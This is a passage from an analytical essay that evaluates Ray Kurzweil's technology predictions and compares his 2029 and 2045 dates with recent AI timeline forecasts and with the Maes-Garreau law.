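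The programmer Dan Luu checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia and found a much lower share accurate, 7 per cent. Scores can differ that much just because one judge gives credit for partly correct predictions and another does not. If a forecaster gets 42 per cent of single claims right, and each prediction contains three independent claims, only about 7 per cent of the predictions will be right in every part. This example shows that a percentage means little without its scoring rule, but it does not explain Luu's figure, which comes from a different list.

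Armstrong considered even 30 per cent much better than chance, since the predictions were fairly specific. But nobody has worked out what chance would give, and a better comparison would be with someone in 1999 who expected existing trends to continue. The prediction for 2019 that the judges rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue, which could be predicted without a law of accelerating returns. The failures are also not independent. The five predictions that the judges unanimously rated false were all about lifelike virtual presence or touch, so one mistaken idea was counted five times.

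The fall from 42 to 24 per cent is informative despite these doubts, because Armstrong used a similar method both times. Kurzweil's defenders suggest that he was right about what would happen but ten years early. If so, most of the 2019 list should be true by 2029. If change takes twice as long as he thought, that will not happen until 2039. His score will probably rise either way, since most of these technologies will not disappear once they exist.

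### From computing power to social change

Kurzweil's record suggests that a trend in a measured quantity is a poor guide to how people's lives will change. In 2010 he argued that medicine had become an information technology and would now improve exponentially. His example was that the cost of reading DNA had halved every year since 1990. The trend continued, and the cost of reading a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to less than $1,000 by 2020, close to one halving a year. But faster DNA reading does not shorten the clinical trials that show whether a drug works, and life expectancy in the United States rose by less than two years over nearly the same period.

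In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. People alive then would see their remaining life expectancy grow as they aged. He based this on his claim that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year every year. Luu objected that the annual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. By 2016 Kurzweil expected life expectancy to reach the predicted rate of increase in 2029, so in 15 years his forecast date had moved 18 years later.

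Social forecasts depend on what people want as well as on what technology allows. Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 most meetings and teaching would be remote. The judges marked this false, but in much of the world it came true for a while in 2020, when the pandemic closed offices and schools. The software had existed for years, but until then most people had preferred to meet in person.

Forecasts that extend a measured quantity are safer, but they can also fail. Kurzweil predicted that a computer costing about $6,000 in 2019 money would perform 20 million billion calculations a second. The blog post *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) found that a more expensive Apple iMac Pro fell short by a factor of about 1,000. That machine was poor value for raw arithmetic, and four of the best consumer graphics cards of 2019 would have cost less than $6,000 and fallen short by a factor of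 about 400, or about 50 for the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. The price of computing fell enormously, but Kurzweil had expected the fall to keep speeding up.

Kurzweil's forecasts about software did better than this division between measurement and inference would suggest. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that he had expected neural networks, speech recognition and machine translation to be in wide use by 2019, which few people would have predicted from the methods of 1999. But the carbon nanotube chips he predicted were nowhere near the market. He was right that cheaper computing would make neural networks useful, though he could not have learned from any price curve which software would benefit.

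### The dates 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's best-known dates are 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. He gave the first in his 1999 book and repeated both in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). His test for 2029 is Alan Turing's, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass by 2029, under rules that give each judge two hours with each candidate. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular character, people took it for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute conversations. That is a much easier test than two hours with a judge who is trying to expose the machine.

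Current forecasts fall on both sides of 2029, largely because their definitions of the goal differ. In July 2026, the forecast on the site Metaculus was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI, which would have to pass a text-only Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and play an old video game. The forecast was October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which must also assemble a complicated model car from its instructions.

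In "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute set a higher standard for AI, asking when it would outperform all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those who assumed this would happen before 2100, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for forecasters with the best records. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

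The AI Futures Project expects faster change. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicts AI automating AI research during 2027, though its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said in November 2025 that his own estimate was around 2030. In its "Q1 2026 Timelines Update", the group estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, a pace that favours earlier dates.

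AI researchers' forecasts have moved closer to Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI. In Katja Grace's surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Kurzweil's date was far outside the mainstream for most of the time he defended it, but it no longer is. If human-level AI does arrive in 2029, he would deserve credit for the date. But it will have arrived with less computing per dollar than his curve required and without the detailed copying of the brain that he expected, so it would give little support to his law.

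The 2045 date is easier to check because it comes from a calculation about hardware. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated that $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second by the mid-2040s. With a trillion dollars a year spent on computing, the machines built in one year would together perform 10³⁵ calculations a second. He put the human brain at 10¹⁶ and rounded the population up to ten billion, which gives 10²⁶ for all of humanity. He chose 2045 because the new machines would then have a billion times the computing power of all human brains combined.

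In 2023, $1,000 bought at most about 10¹⁴ calculations a second, which left about 40 doublings to reach the 10²⁶ that Kurzweil forecast for 2045. To meet that date, computing per dollar would have to double every six or seven months. At the doubling time of 1.7 years that Epoch AI measured for recent AI chips, it would reach his figure in about 2090. Better software could produce the same intelligence with less hardware, and an intelligence explosion could make the calculation irrelevant, but computing per dollar, the measure Kurzweil chose, is several decades behind his schedule.

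### Whether forecasters choose dates they will live to see

Kurzweil, born in 1948, will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. Critics often suspect that such dates reflect a hope of being saved from death. In 1993 the computer scientist Pattie Maes listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and compared each predicted date with the year the person would turn 70. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case. The writer Kevin Kelly later named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. In his version, people who welcome a future technology expect it to arrive at about the latest date they could live to see.

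The Maes-Garreau law holds that forecasters tend to predict such advances within their own lifetimes. The evidence for the law was anecdotal, and a larger dataset did not support it. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, took 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI from a collection of 257 predictions and compared them with each forecaster's life expectancy. Many of the dates fell well before the forecaster's expected death, and many fell well after. This weakens the law as a general rule about AI forecasts, but Maes's list was about copying minds into computers, where the personal motive is stronger.

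Armstrong and Sotala did find, instead, that more than a third of the forecasters put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were writing. This habit alone would place most dates within a middle-aged forecaster's lifetime, even if nobody was thinking about death. Comparing forecasters of different ages could distinguish the two explanations. If people choose dates they will live to see, a forecaster of 30 should allow far more time than one of 60, but if they habitually say "about twenty years", both should allow the same.

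Moravec fits neither pattern, because the wait he predicted grew longer as he aged. In his twenties he thought the necessary computer could be ten years away, and soon afterwards he said twenty. By his late thirties his estimate was 2020 or 2030. *Rise of the Robots*, published when he was 51, gave 2040, when he would be about 91. Kurzweil has kept the same date since he was about 50, so his wait has fallen from thirty years to three.
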